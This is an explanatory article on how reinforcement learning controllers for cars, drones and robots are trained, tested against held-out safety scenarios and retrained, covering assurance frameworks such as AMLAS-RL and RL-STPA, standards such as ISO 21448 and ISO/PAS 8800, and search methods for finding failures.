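# Training, testing and retraining a reinforcement learning controller until it passes held-out safety scenarios

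## The loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers let a program try actions, usually in simulation, and give it a higher score when things go well, rather than writing rules for when a car should brake or how a drone should tilt in the wind. Over many attempts the program settles on behaviour that earns a high score. Because nobody wrote that behaviour down, engineers can't tell whether it is safe by reading the code. They have to test it, and when a test goes badly they change the training and try again.

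In an orderly version of the loop, the developers train the controller, test it on situations it has not encountered, keep the situations in which it fails, change the training and repeat. They release the controller only when it passes a final test on situations that they themselves have never seen. How much evidence of safety that pass provides depends on how they ran every earlier step.

### What the controller learns, and from what

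The learner is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Control engineers call these the controller and the plant (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. For a car following another car, the state might be its own speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The agent picks an action, such as braking at 3 metres per second squared. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes, and training adjusts that network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. For the car, it could end with a crash or after a minute of driving.

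The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of six things:

$$M = (S, A, r, P, \mu, \gamma)$$

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, r the reward function, P the probability of each next state given the present state and action, μ the distribution of starting states, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

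$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The objective adds up the rewards in an episode, discounting later rewards more, and averages the totals over episodes. Each of these operations can hurt. Because of the averaging, a policy can make up for a crash in a rare episode by doing slightly better in a great many ordinary ones. The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy's rule of thumb is that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds to stop. A penalty of 100 for a crash five seconds away adds only about 8 to the agent's total penalty at γ = 0.95, compared with about 60 at γ = 0.99.

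Designers can also overlook how rewards add up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched expert practitioners write rewards and found that they typically graded each state and action by how good it looked, although the algorithm works on the sum. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1 point for every step the car spends too close to the car ahead and 50 points for a crash, which ends the episode. In traffic so dense that other drivers fill every gap, a car that drives too close for a minute loses nearly 100 points at γ = 0.99. A car that crashes at once loses 50, so the optimal policy is to crash.

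Learning can take millions of steps, and the controller performs badly in the early ones, so most of it happens in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and action. A scenario is one situation for the simulator to run, fully specified by its starting state, surroundings, disturbances and the behaviour of everyone else. Strictly, each scenario is a slightly different decision process, with its own road surface or impatient driver, for example. Murphy describes this arrangement as a contextual Markov decision process, and notes that coping with new environments is a different skill from coping with new states inside a familiar one. Tests on unseen scenarios measure the first skill.

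### The loop as an algorithm

1. Set the requirements. In: a description of the operating domain (the range of conditions in which the controller has to work) and a list of what can go wrong there. Out: requirements that a program can check on a recorded episode; separate scenarios for training, development and acceptance, with the acceptance scenarios locked away; and a gate, the rule that will turn the final results into a decision.
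2. Train. In: the simulator, the training scenarios, a reward function, and settings such as the discount factor and the length of training. Out: a policy and a log of how the training went.
3. Run the development tests, which are scenarios that the developers may look at and learn from. In: the policy, with learning switched off, and the development scenarios. Out: a pass or fail for each, with a recording. If nothing fails, go to step 8.
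4. Save the failures. In: the failed episodes. Out: new entries in the failure library, each with the exact scenario, the version of the policy that failed, and the state, action and reward at every step.
5. Change the training. In: the library and the developers' best guess at the cause. Out: new training scenarios, new settings or a new reward, often through reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to steer what the agent learns.
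6. Retrain. In: the changed set-up, plus either a blank network or the old policy as a starting point. Out: a new policy.
7. Retest. In: the new policy, the whole failure library and the development tests. Out: a list of old failures now repaired, old failures that remain, and regressions, which are scenarios that an earlier version passed and the new one fails. If anything fails, go back to step 4.
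8. Open the acceptance set. In: one frozen policy and the locked scenarios. Out: results, which go to whoever applies the gate.
9. Deploy or return. In: those results and the gate. Out: a released controller, or an order to go back to step 5. If round after round ends this way, the fault may lie in step 1, with a requirement that no policy can meet or an operating domain that is too wide.

The loop trains the controller with a reward and tests it against requirements, which must be kept separate from the reward. If developers tested with the reward itself, the tests would not detect a badly written reward. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, for example, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) train a small simulated delivery vehicle with a reward for getting closer to its goal, and test whether it arrives before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.

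Step 5 involves more guesswork than a programmer might expect. In ordinary software, a failing test usually leads to lines of code that a person can correct. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) warns that with a learned model, it is hard to work out what change would fix a problem found in testing. The developers can only change the training conditions, retrain and test the result. Retraining also changes the whole network, including the parts that handled other scenarios well, so step 7 repeats tests that the agent has already passed.

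### Why three groups of scenarios

Training scenarios shape the policy directly, because the algorithm adjusts the network until it does well on them. A good result on these scenarios may mean that the agent has learned to drive, or only that it has learned those scenarios, so the developers need a second group of scenarios that the algorithm never trains on.

Repeated use also makes the second group, the development scenarios, a less reliable test, though less obviously. The algorithm never trains on these scenarios, but the developers use the results to adjust penalties and training length, and they keep whichever version scores best. After enough tries, part of the winning version's advantage comes from fitting those particular scenarios. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found this effect with random seeds, the numbers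 that start a program's random number generator. Which settings looked best could depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, so they recommend keeping separate seeds for the final test. Scenarios differ from each other far more than seeds do, so the case for separating them is at least as strong.

The third group, the acceptance set, therefore consists of held-out scenarios that are kept from the developers and used only to decide whether to deploy the policy. Neither the policy nor any decision about how to train it may depend on them. Skipping the second group would not save any work, because the developers need something to learn from between rounds and would have only the acceptance set.

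A saved failure stops being a held-out test once it enters training. Until then, the agent's result on it is evidence of how the agent handles situations it has not practised. Afterwards, a good result may only show that the algorithm has fitted that one case, since a large network can learn to brake for a particular lorry on a particular bend without learning how to respond to lorries in general. The AMLAS guidance gives this as its reason for hiding the final test data from developers: for any single sample, someone can find a model that avoids the failure but is still weak against the wider class of failures it belongs to. The same applies to close variants of the saved scenario if they enter training. Keeping the scenario out of the training data only partly solves the problem, since developers who choose a reward because it fixes that failure have also used the scenario.

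The saved failure is still worth running as a regression test. A pass means that the old fault has not come back in that form, but it is not evidence that the agent handles new situations.

### One round with an invented car

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team wants a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from other traffic on a motorway. The car must always stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and the vehicle behind must never run into it. The team generates 10,000 scenarios for training, 400 for development and 500 for acceptance, and gives the acceptance scenarios to a colleague outside the project. To be accepted, the controller must pass all 500.

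The first version fails 22 of the 400 development tests. In 15 of them the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road, and in 7 another car cuts in at close range. The team saves all 22 and checks the training scenarios, where hard braking in the wet turns out to be very rare. So it adds 2,000 training scenarios, made up of the 22 failures and 1,978 variants of them. It also doubles the penalty for a short gap. That completes the round. The next one opens with retraining, and then with these tests:

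| Test | Scenarios | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, development tests | 400 | 22 |
| Version 2, the saved failures | 22 | 2 |
| Version 2, development tests that version 1 passed | 378 | 6 |
| Version 2, fresh development scenarios | 400 | 14 |

Version 2 fixes 20 of the 22 saved failures, and the remaining two are both cut-ins. It also introduces six regressions. The recordings show that the heavier penalty, which fixed the earlier failures, now makes the car brake sharply whenever the gap shrinks a little, and on a dry road the driver behind cannot react in time.

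The last row gives the most trustworthy failure rate, 3.5% on 400 fresh scenarios from the same generator as the original 400. The rate on the original set fell from 5.5% to 2%, but 22 of those scenarios have since been used for training. The counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the difference between 2% and 3.5%, though one would expect a lower rate on a set that includes training scenarios. The six regressions and the 14 new failures go into the library, which now holds 42 scenarios, and the acceptance set stays locked.

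Suppose that by the fifth round the car passes every scenario in the library and in a fresh batch of development tests. The colleague then runs the 500 acceptance scenarios and finds three failures. The gate requires zero failures, so the controller goes back for retraining. The team will want to look at the three failed scenarios, but if it does, they become development scenarios and the acceptance set is no longer entirely unseen.

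### Where the practice comes from

Most of this loop is long-standing practice. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) describe the common procedure, which is to train an agent, evaluate the final policy and, if it does poorly, tune the settings or adjust the reward and start training again. They compare this to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails, and propose repairing the existing policy instead. They also point out that published figures for the amount of training usually leave out the restarts. For example, a controller that needed ten million steps in its final run, after nineteen abandoned runs of the same length, took two hundred million steps in total.

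Designing rewards by trial and error is close to universal. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' accounts of how they had designed the rewards in eight self-driving publications. All eight rewards had been adjusted by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Recently, language models have taken over part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward as code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one iteration, for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, the model wrote eight rewards. The best of the resulting policies succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

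That habit doesn't require a failure library or a locked set of scenarios, and "satisfactory" can mean only that the researcher liked the latest result. With the gate, trial and error could support a decision to deploy, but the gate also makes it tempting to read too much into a good result.

### Improved, passed, safe

An agent has improved if its new version does better than the old one on the same kind of scenario. The invented car's failure rate on fresh scenarios fell from 5.5% to 3.5%, but the car was still unfit for the road.

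A pass means that one frozen policy met one pass rule on one set of scenarios. Passing doesn't require a comparison with earlier versions, so if the rule allows a few failures, a new version can pass while being worse than the one it replaces.

Calling the agent safe is a claim about its whole operating domain, including situations nobody thought to simulate and harms nobody thought to measure. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings of "safe" in the research literature: consistent performance, respect for stated constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for people to intervene. A held-out test mainly checks the first two, and only for the constraints that someone wrote down.

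The reward-design comparison shows that a policy can score well and still behave unacceptably. Two of its authors rated recordings of simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, which hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, scored about as well. The study is small, with only two raters, but another case hardly needs human judgement. A simulated care robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, also scored above 75%, and at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A gate set at 75% would have given this robot a false pass, which is when an agent gets through the gate without meeting the safety requirement.

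## Safety processes built around the loop

The care robot would have passed wrongly because somebody chose the wrong quantity for its pass/fail test, and retraining can't fix that. Safety engineers guard against such mistakes by making developers justify their choice of requirements, scenarios and pass mark in writing. The justification is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. An outsider can then challenge a particular step of the argument, which is hard to do with only a test score.

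Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out the top level of a safety argument for a system that keeps learning while in use. Their claim that the system is acceptably safe rests on four others: the system is safe in its present configuration, its behaviour changes without introducing a new hazard when it learns, it can move safely into a fail-safe state if no safe change is possible, and that state is itself safe. In the loop, developers freeze the controller before release, so the claim about change applies to retraining instead, and version 6 must not have a hazard that version 5 lacked. Regression tests provide some of the evidence for this.

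Bragg and Habli left the evidence for all four claims to later work and listed seven open problems, several of which engineering can't settle. For instance, someone has to decide whose values determine what is acceptable and how much risk a given benefit justifies. They also warn that too many safety constraints could make a system less safe overall, because the constraints may forbid a way of reducing risk that the agent has learned and its designers never thought of.

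### Six stages and three plans

The AMLAS assurance guidance assumes supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent has no such set, because it produces its own data by acting. Imrie and colleagues, whose small delivery vehicle was mentioned earlier, adapted AMLAS for reinforcement learning to create AMLAS-RL. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, which the team assembles from a template and that stage's evidence.

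1. Safety scoping. Engineers describe the whole system, its surroundings and the job of the learned component, and work out which safety requirements that component has to meet. AMLAS-RL takes the correctness of these requirements as given, so the evidence for them belongs elsewhere in the safety case.
2. Safety requirements. Engineers translate the requirements into something a reinforcement learning team can build to. For an image classifier, the result might be a limit on missed pedestrians. A controller needs less translation, because its actions largely are the system's behaviour, but engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions. This stage also flags any requirement that pulls against the goal, so that whoever writes the reward knows about the trade-off.
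3. Data management. The teams write three plans, one each for training, internal testing and verification.
4. Model learning. The developers write the reward, train one or more candidates, run the internal tests and hand over the best candidate. A log records the design choices, including the reward.
5. Verification. A separate team tests the chosen policy according to its own plan.
6. Deployment. Engineers put the policy into the full system and run realistic operations. They keep a log of erroneous behaviour, which has to cover sequences of states, since a fault may build up over many steps.

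If a requirement turns out not to hold, the team goes back to an earlier stage with everything it has produced so far.

The third stage of AMLAS-RL differs most from AMLAS. In AMLAS, the team sorts data into sets and checks whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In AMLAS-RL, the team applies those four checks to the simulator and how it is used. Relevance means that the simulated sensors match those on the deployed system, and accuracy means that the physics is right. Completeness means that the simulator covers the operating domain, and balance means that training returns the agent to important states often enough. The training plan then specifies which simulator to use, how episodes start and end, and what to record. The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate their own candidates, much like the development tests in the loop.

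Under AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers may not see it while they are building the system. Withholding the test examples can be enough when the data set is fixed, but a developer who knows how simulated test scenarios are generated can produce as many near-copies as the training run can use. AMLAS-RL therefore withholds the generation method as well as the scenarios.

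### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues' vehicle has two driven wheels and has to reach a goal somewhere in a simulated arena. The arena contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which could harm the cargo. The policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of the two wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. There are three requirements:

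- It reaches the goal with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. A hazard study had put the substantial risk to the cargo at around 20 timesteps in total.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions, because a damaged vehicle is a danger to the people who retrieve it.

The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes and then ran 1,000 internal trials, with everything placed at random in both. The results met the requirements, so the policy went to the verification team. That team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a statistical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

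| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, targeted | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Verification, statistical model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The two random tests agree closely, as expected, since both drew their missions in the same way as training did. Hiding the plan proved useful in the targeted trials, which put the vehicle in a situation the developers had not singled out. Surprisingly, the vehicle kept within the collision limit there, but it failed the other two requirements because it reached the goal too rarely and stayed too long in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans, but they report no second round.

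The vehicle's first requirement sets a probability of 0.6 without specifying which missions it covers, so whether the vehicle failed depends on how one reads it. If the requirement applies to the average over random missions, the vehicle passed by two missions in the internal test. If the 60% has to hold wherever the vehicle starts, the vehicle failed by six missions in the targeted trials. Chance alone could produce either margin. Imrie and colleagues took the stricter reading, which seems wise, but a developer under time pressure could have used the same document to argue for the looser one.

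The problem is worse for the second requirement, which limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, because the tests report only averages. Suppose the vehicle spends no time in unsafe zones on half the missions and 32 timesteps there on the other half. The average is 16, under the limit of 20, although half the missions break the rule. So even the random trials don't show that the vehicle met this requirement. The team could have checked this by counting the missions that exceeded the limit.

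The 60.4% in the last row of the table is another estimate of the success rate, not a proven rate. The verifiers reduced each moment of a mission to four facts: the vehicle's status (travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or arrived), its remaining energy, its distance from the obstacle and its distance from the unsafe zones. They used the 5,000 trials to estimate how likely each such state is to follow another, and a program called PRISM calculated the chances of arriving and crashing, a technique known as model checking. PRISM's arithmetic may be exact, but it uses probabilities estimated from simulation, and the result also depends on the four facts being enough to describe the situation.

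The paper contains mistakes that would matter in a real safety case. It defines label 2 as a collision and label 3 as reaching the goal, but its requirement formulas swap them. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reward formula subtracts a cost, but the printed costs are already negative (−0.1 for an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision), so hitting the obstacle would add 10 points to the reward. The reported collision rate of 7.56% over 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number. The vehicle crashed too rarely for the team to have trained it with the reward as printed, so these are probably errors in the write-up only. However, a reviewer working from the paper would be approving formulas that the team didn't use.

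With AMLAS-RL, a developer can show where each requirement came from, how training addressed it, and how verifiers tested it using a hidden test plan. But the numbers in the requirements are still a matter of judgement. Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60% figure only to domain knowledge, and it allows a vehicle that runs out of energy on the way in about a third of random missions. The verifiers also have to think of the right targeted tests, and someone has to show that the simulator is accurate. That was easy here because the vehicle exists only in simulation, so the simulator is accurate by definition. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

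Requirements can also leave out something important, and stage 6 is the team's last chance to notice. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three requirements and still be dangerous, depending on how it carries its load. The team would discover this only by watching whole deliveries, including what happens before and after the drive. If the log showed crashes, the team might add a shield, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one while the vehicle runs.

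### Working back from the accident

AMLAS-RL needs a list of hazards to start from. One way to draw it up is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. For example, an aircraft can crash with every part working because the right command came too late. Analysts normally diagram who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back, then consider how each command could do harm.

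That doesn't work for a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because it has no internal control hierarchy to diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the mission into phases and leaves the controller whole. The agent trains on the whole mission with a single reward so that it can learn behaviour that spans several phases. Analysts then test it one phase at a time.

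The example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The analysis begins with the losses to prevent: death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The analysts then identify three hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses: the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, never reaches its target, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance.

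For each phase, they list the unsafe control actions, the ways in which the agent could create a hazard by acting or failing to act. STPA has standard prompts for this, and for obstacle avoidance they produced four entries:

- The drone does nothing as it approaches an obstacle.
- It dodges when there is no obstacle.
- It dodges too late.
- It dodges too weakly.

The method uses a worst-case assumption, so an unsafe action counts as leading to its hazard even if nothing goes wrong when the drone takes it.

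To find out when these actions happen, the analysts disturb the simulation. They can add noise to the sensors, block up to half the field of view, delay the images by up to five frames, make the motors respond late or imprecisely, add fog or moving obstacles, and raise the wind to 40 miles per hour. The aim is to work through a grid of such disturbances, but testing just five levels of each of the seven that have numerical ranges would give 78,125 combinations, and flying each combination 20 times would take more than 1.5 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues illustrate the method with wind and with a different arrangement of trees, and leave more efficient search methods to future work.

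In the test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a target at the same distance on the other side.

| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25, light breeze | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5, light wind | 95% |
| One tree | 9, medium wind | 55% |
| One tree | 18, heavy wind | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The recorded flights, 20 for each plotted case, point mainly to the fourth unsafe action. With three trees, the drone didn't dodge hard enough. In medium wind, it sometimes dodged too little and sometimes too much.

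Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That is generous, given their own evidence. The drone failed in 5% of flights at 4.5 metres per second. Even in still air, where it always reached the target, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit. They list that as a hazard and prohibit it in their first safety constraint, but evidently don't count it as a failure when calculating the success rate. The wind limit is the last level they tested before the results collapsed, and they tested nothing between 4.5 and 9 metres per second.

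To make the drone cope with more than this, a developer has to retrain it. The analysis led to two changes. A new reward term penalises the drone for coming too close to obstacles, and extra stages of training expose it to each wind level in turn for 3 million timesteps, on top of the original 20 million. The paper omits the retraining results for lack of space, but in slides from September 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues report that success rose from 55% to 95% after they introduced wind into training.

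That improvement is hard to interpret. The slides list the 55% under heavy wind, but the paper lists it under medium wind. In the slides, the drone keeps its minimum distance in the windless test, which the paper contradicts. The slides also omit the wind speed and the number of flights behind the 95%. The paper's training scheme suggests that the drone trained on each wind level and that the retest used one of them. If so, the 95% shows that a known failure is mostly repaired, but not how the drone would perform in unfamiliar wind. There is also no new result for still air, so a regression there would go unnoticed.

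In the slides, RL-STPA is part of a longer procedure, the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process. Its seven steps are requirements, simulator, reward, training, evaluation, comparison of the trained agents, and use. Developers repeat the procedure for every algorithm they are considering, and experience in use leads to new requirements. Neither the slides nor the paper provides for a separate verification team or a hidden plan. The RL-STPA cycle ends when the agent meets all the safety criteria in the same evaluation that guided its retraining. RL-STPA therefore organises the loop's development tests but has no acceptance set.

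The method's strength is that it links tests to harm. A developer can trace a flight in medium wind to a weak dodge, then to a hazard, and then to a wrecked drone or an injured person. This helps the team argue that it looked for each listed loss in each phase of the mission, and that the drone should operate only where the tests went well. Experts still decide how to divide the mission, which disturbances to try and how much failure to accept. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases and depends on an accurate simulator.

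### Questions in place of claims

In both processes, developers build a case for a conclusion they want to reach. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) think this can reinforce bias and suggest starting from questions instead. The three broad goals of their framework, SAFE-RL, are readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. The framework divides these goals into ten subgoals and 17 questions, and the developer has to support every answer with evidence or a justification.

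One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those it trained on. A developer working on keeping drones apart answered that the system would measure how far each observation is from the training data and raise an alert when the distance crosses a threshold. Another, who worked on drone routes and battery use, wrote "I don't have a complete answer for this" and then assumed that the drone would have some sort of anomaly detection. The published table marks that reply with a question mark and a tick. Answering the questions can therefore reveal a gap, but the reviewer decides whether it matters. All three people who tried the framework had also helped to shape it, so they were not independent testers.

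### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 26262, the long-standing safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. But a learned controller can cause a crash with every part working, for example because it never learned to handle a wet bend. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers hazards of this kind, which arise because the specification left something out or the system doesn't perform well enough. It applies where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its situation through complex sensors and algorithms, from driver assistance to full automation.

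*What is SOTIF?*, a guide from the simulation software maker Ansys, explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known or unknown to the developers and whether they are safe or unsafe. Most of the work is finding unknown unsafe scenarios and then dealing with them.

The drone example shows how a scenario moves between areas. A 9-metre-per-second wind was an unknown unsafe scenario until the perturbation tests made it a known one. The developers could then retrain the drone until it could fly safely in such wind, which would make the scenario known and safe, or forbid flights in those conditions. ISO 21448 provides for both remedies and calls the second a functional restriction. A failure library is, in effect, a list of scenarios that were known and unsafe for some earlier version of the controller.

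Nobody can list the scenarios in the unknown unsafe area. Search methods can shrink it by finding failures, but the developers still have to estimate the risk from whatever they haven't found. ISO 21448 covers that estimate in a separate clause from the evaluation of known scenarios. The loop's acceptance set contributes to the estimate, but only for the kinds of situation someone thought to include. If the scenario generator can't produce hail, for example, 500 passes are no evidence of how the controller handles hail.

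A developer who follows the standard can argue that the total remaining risk, from known and unknown scenarios, meets criteria the team had to specify during the work. ISO defines the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable. The estimate for unknown scenarios will always be the weaker part of the argument. ISO has registered a second edition as a project, and a working group has prepared a draft.

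### Where the rules stand in 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers machine learning in road vehicles, which ISO 21448 does not specifically address. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues ahead of a full standard. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles that each project can use to write its own assurance argument.

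Much of ISO/PAS 8800 suits the loop. It has sections on iterative development, on safety analysis based on test results, and on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a system already in use. An annex gives an example of STPA. The more specific parts fit less well. The section on deriving detailed safety requirements for a learned model concerns supervised learning, with no counterpart for reinforcement learning, and an entire clause deals with the life cycle of data sets. A team with a reinforcement learning controller would have to adapt much of this itself, as Imrie and colleagues did with AMLAS.

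ISO already lists the specification for revision. A new ISO 8800 series is at an early stage. ISO plans a first part on vocabulary and a second containing general requirements and a safety life cycle for any AI technology, as a foundation for more detailed parts on particular methods. Only those later parts could close the gap for reinforcement learning, and none is guaranteed to. Work on two supporting reports began on 2 June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could be more useful for designing a gate, since the present specification leaves so much of the argument to each project.

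Aviation is stricter about what goes into service, and it came to reinforcement learning late. By 2021 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean had worked out a W-shaped development process for machine learning. The classical process is a V, with designs on the way down and matching tests on the way up. The W adds steps for managing data and training the model, with independent verification of both, similar to AMLAS-RL's use of a separate verification team. But in 2024, *Certification of reinforcement learning applications* found that existing rules still gave reinforcement learning systems in air transport no adequate way to show compliance.

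EASA's first proposal for AI rules, from 2025, didn't change that. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, the agency proposed a third issue of its technical guidance, a concept paper on AI, which includes reinforcement learning for the first time (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance from systems that assist people or work alongside them to advanced automation, where the human may be far away or not involved during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August.

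However, a concept paper is not a rule, and the rules are some way off. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on its first proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, was still to come. A company with a learned flight controller can already write a safety case along the lines of AMLAS-RL or RL-STPA, but can't yet look up which evidence the regulator will accept.

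## Finding scenarios in which the agent fails

Safety engineers can list the hazards to look for, but testers have to find the scenarios in which the agent runs into them. Most of this search happens in the loop's development tests, and it gets harder as the agent improves. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. Few teams test for as long as they train, but even if the researchers had tested it on another 300,000 random episodes, they would have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

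### Building a robustness test

A robustness test measures how far conditions can depart from normal before the agent fails. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues ran such a test on an agent they had trained to steer a high-speed aerospace vehicle through an emergency descent. They disturbed the vehicle's altitude, speed and flight-path angle, and worked out how much the agent could tolerate.

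Testers start by choosing the scenario parameters, the quantities they can set before a run. For a car on a motorway, these could be its speed, the gap ahead, the grip of the road and the moment when another car cuts in. Testers then add disturbances, such as sensor noise or brakes that respond late. They also need a pass criterion that a program can check on a recording of the run. A pass or fail result is enough to decide whether to accept the controller, but most methods of searching for failures need a score, such as the smallest gap during the run, because a score distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass.

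The same scenario can end differently from one run to the next, so testers have to repeat it. Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a run as c(x, Z), where x stands for the parameters that the tester controls and Z for all the randomness that the tester doesn't. The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which gives each scenario its own failure probability:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{P}\left(c(x, Z) = 1\right)$$

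A scenario that ends in a crash one time in ten will pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time. To have a probability q of seeing such an event at least once, when each run produces it with probability p, a tester needs this many runs:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so n is 22.

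### Why random tests and grids miss rare failures

The formula also applies to random sampling, with p now the share of all scenarios in which the agent fails. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, n is about 3/p. If a car fails in 1 scenario in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 random scenarios. With only 400, the size of the invented team's development set, they have a 96% chance of finding no failures.

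A grid tests every combination of a few chosen levels of each parameter, but it can miss failures that occur only between those levels. Suppose the car crashes only when four parameters (the gap, the closing speed, the grip of the road and the timing of a cut-in) each fall within a particular 5% of their range. A grid with ten levels per parameter takes 10,000 runs, and its levels are about 10% apart, so the dangerous window can easily lie between them. To be sure of hitting it, the testers need levels no more than 5% apart, which means 21 levels per parameter and 194,481 runs. Random sampling hits this window once in 160,000 tries on average, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 480,000 runs.

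Grids are still useful for one or two parameters, where they produce a readable map like the drone's wind table. With three or more, testers need a method that uses earlier results to choose the next scenario.

### Backtracking to the edge of disaster

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. They begin by solving the level without the agent:

1. A search program tries actions from the start of the level, repeating them to allow for chance. Whenever a path ends in a lost life, the program backs up and tries something else, until it reaches the end of the level.
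2. The successful path becomes the reference. The program marks each point on it where a different action led only to dead ends. At these boundary states the level is still winnable, but a wrong move makes the loss certain.
3. The testers replay the reference actions up to a boundary state and hand control to the agent.
4. The agent fails the test if it loses a life within the next 40 steps. The testers run each test ten times.

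The agents were trained for 80,000 episodes, twice the recommended amount. An agent with only two actions, running and jumping to the right, failed 10% of these tests, and the agent with the most actions failed about 38%. Starting the agents slightly before or after the boundary states exposed further failures. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a cluster.

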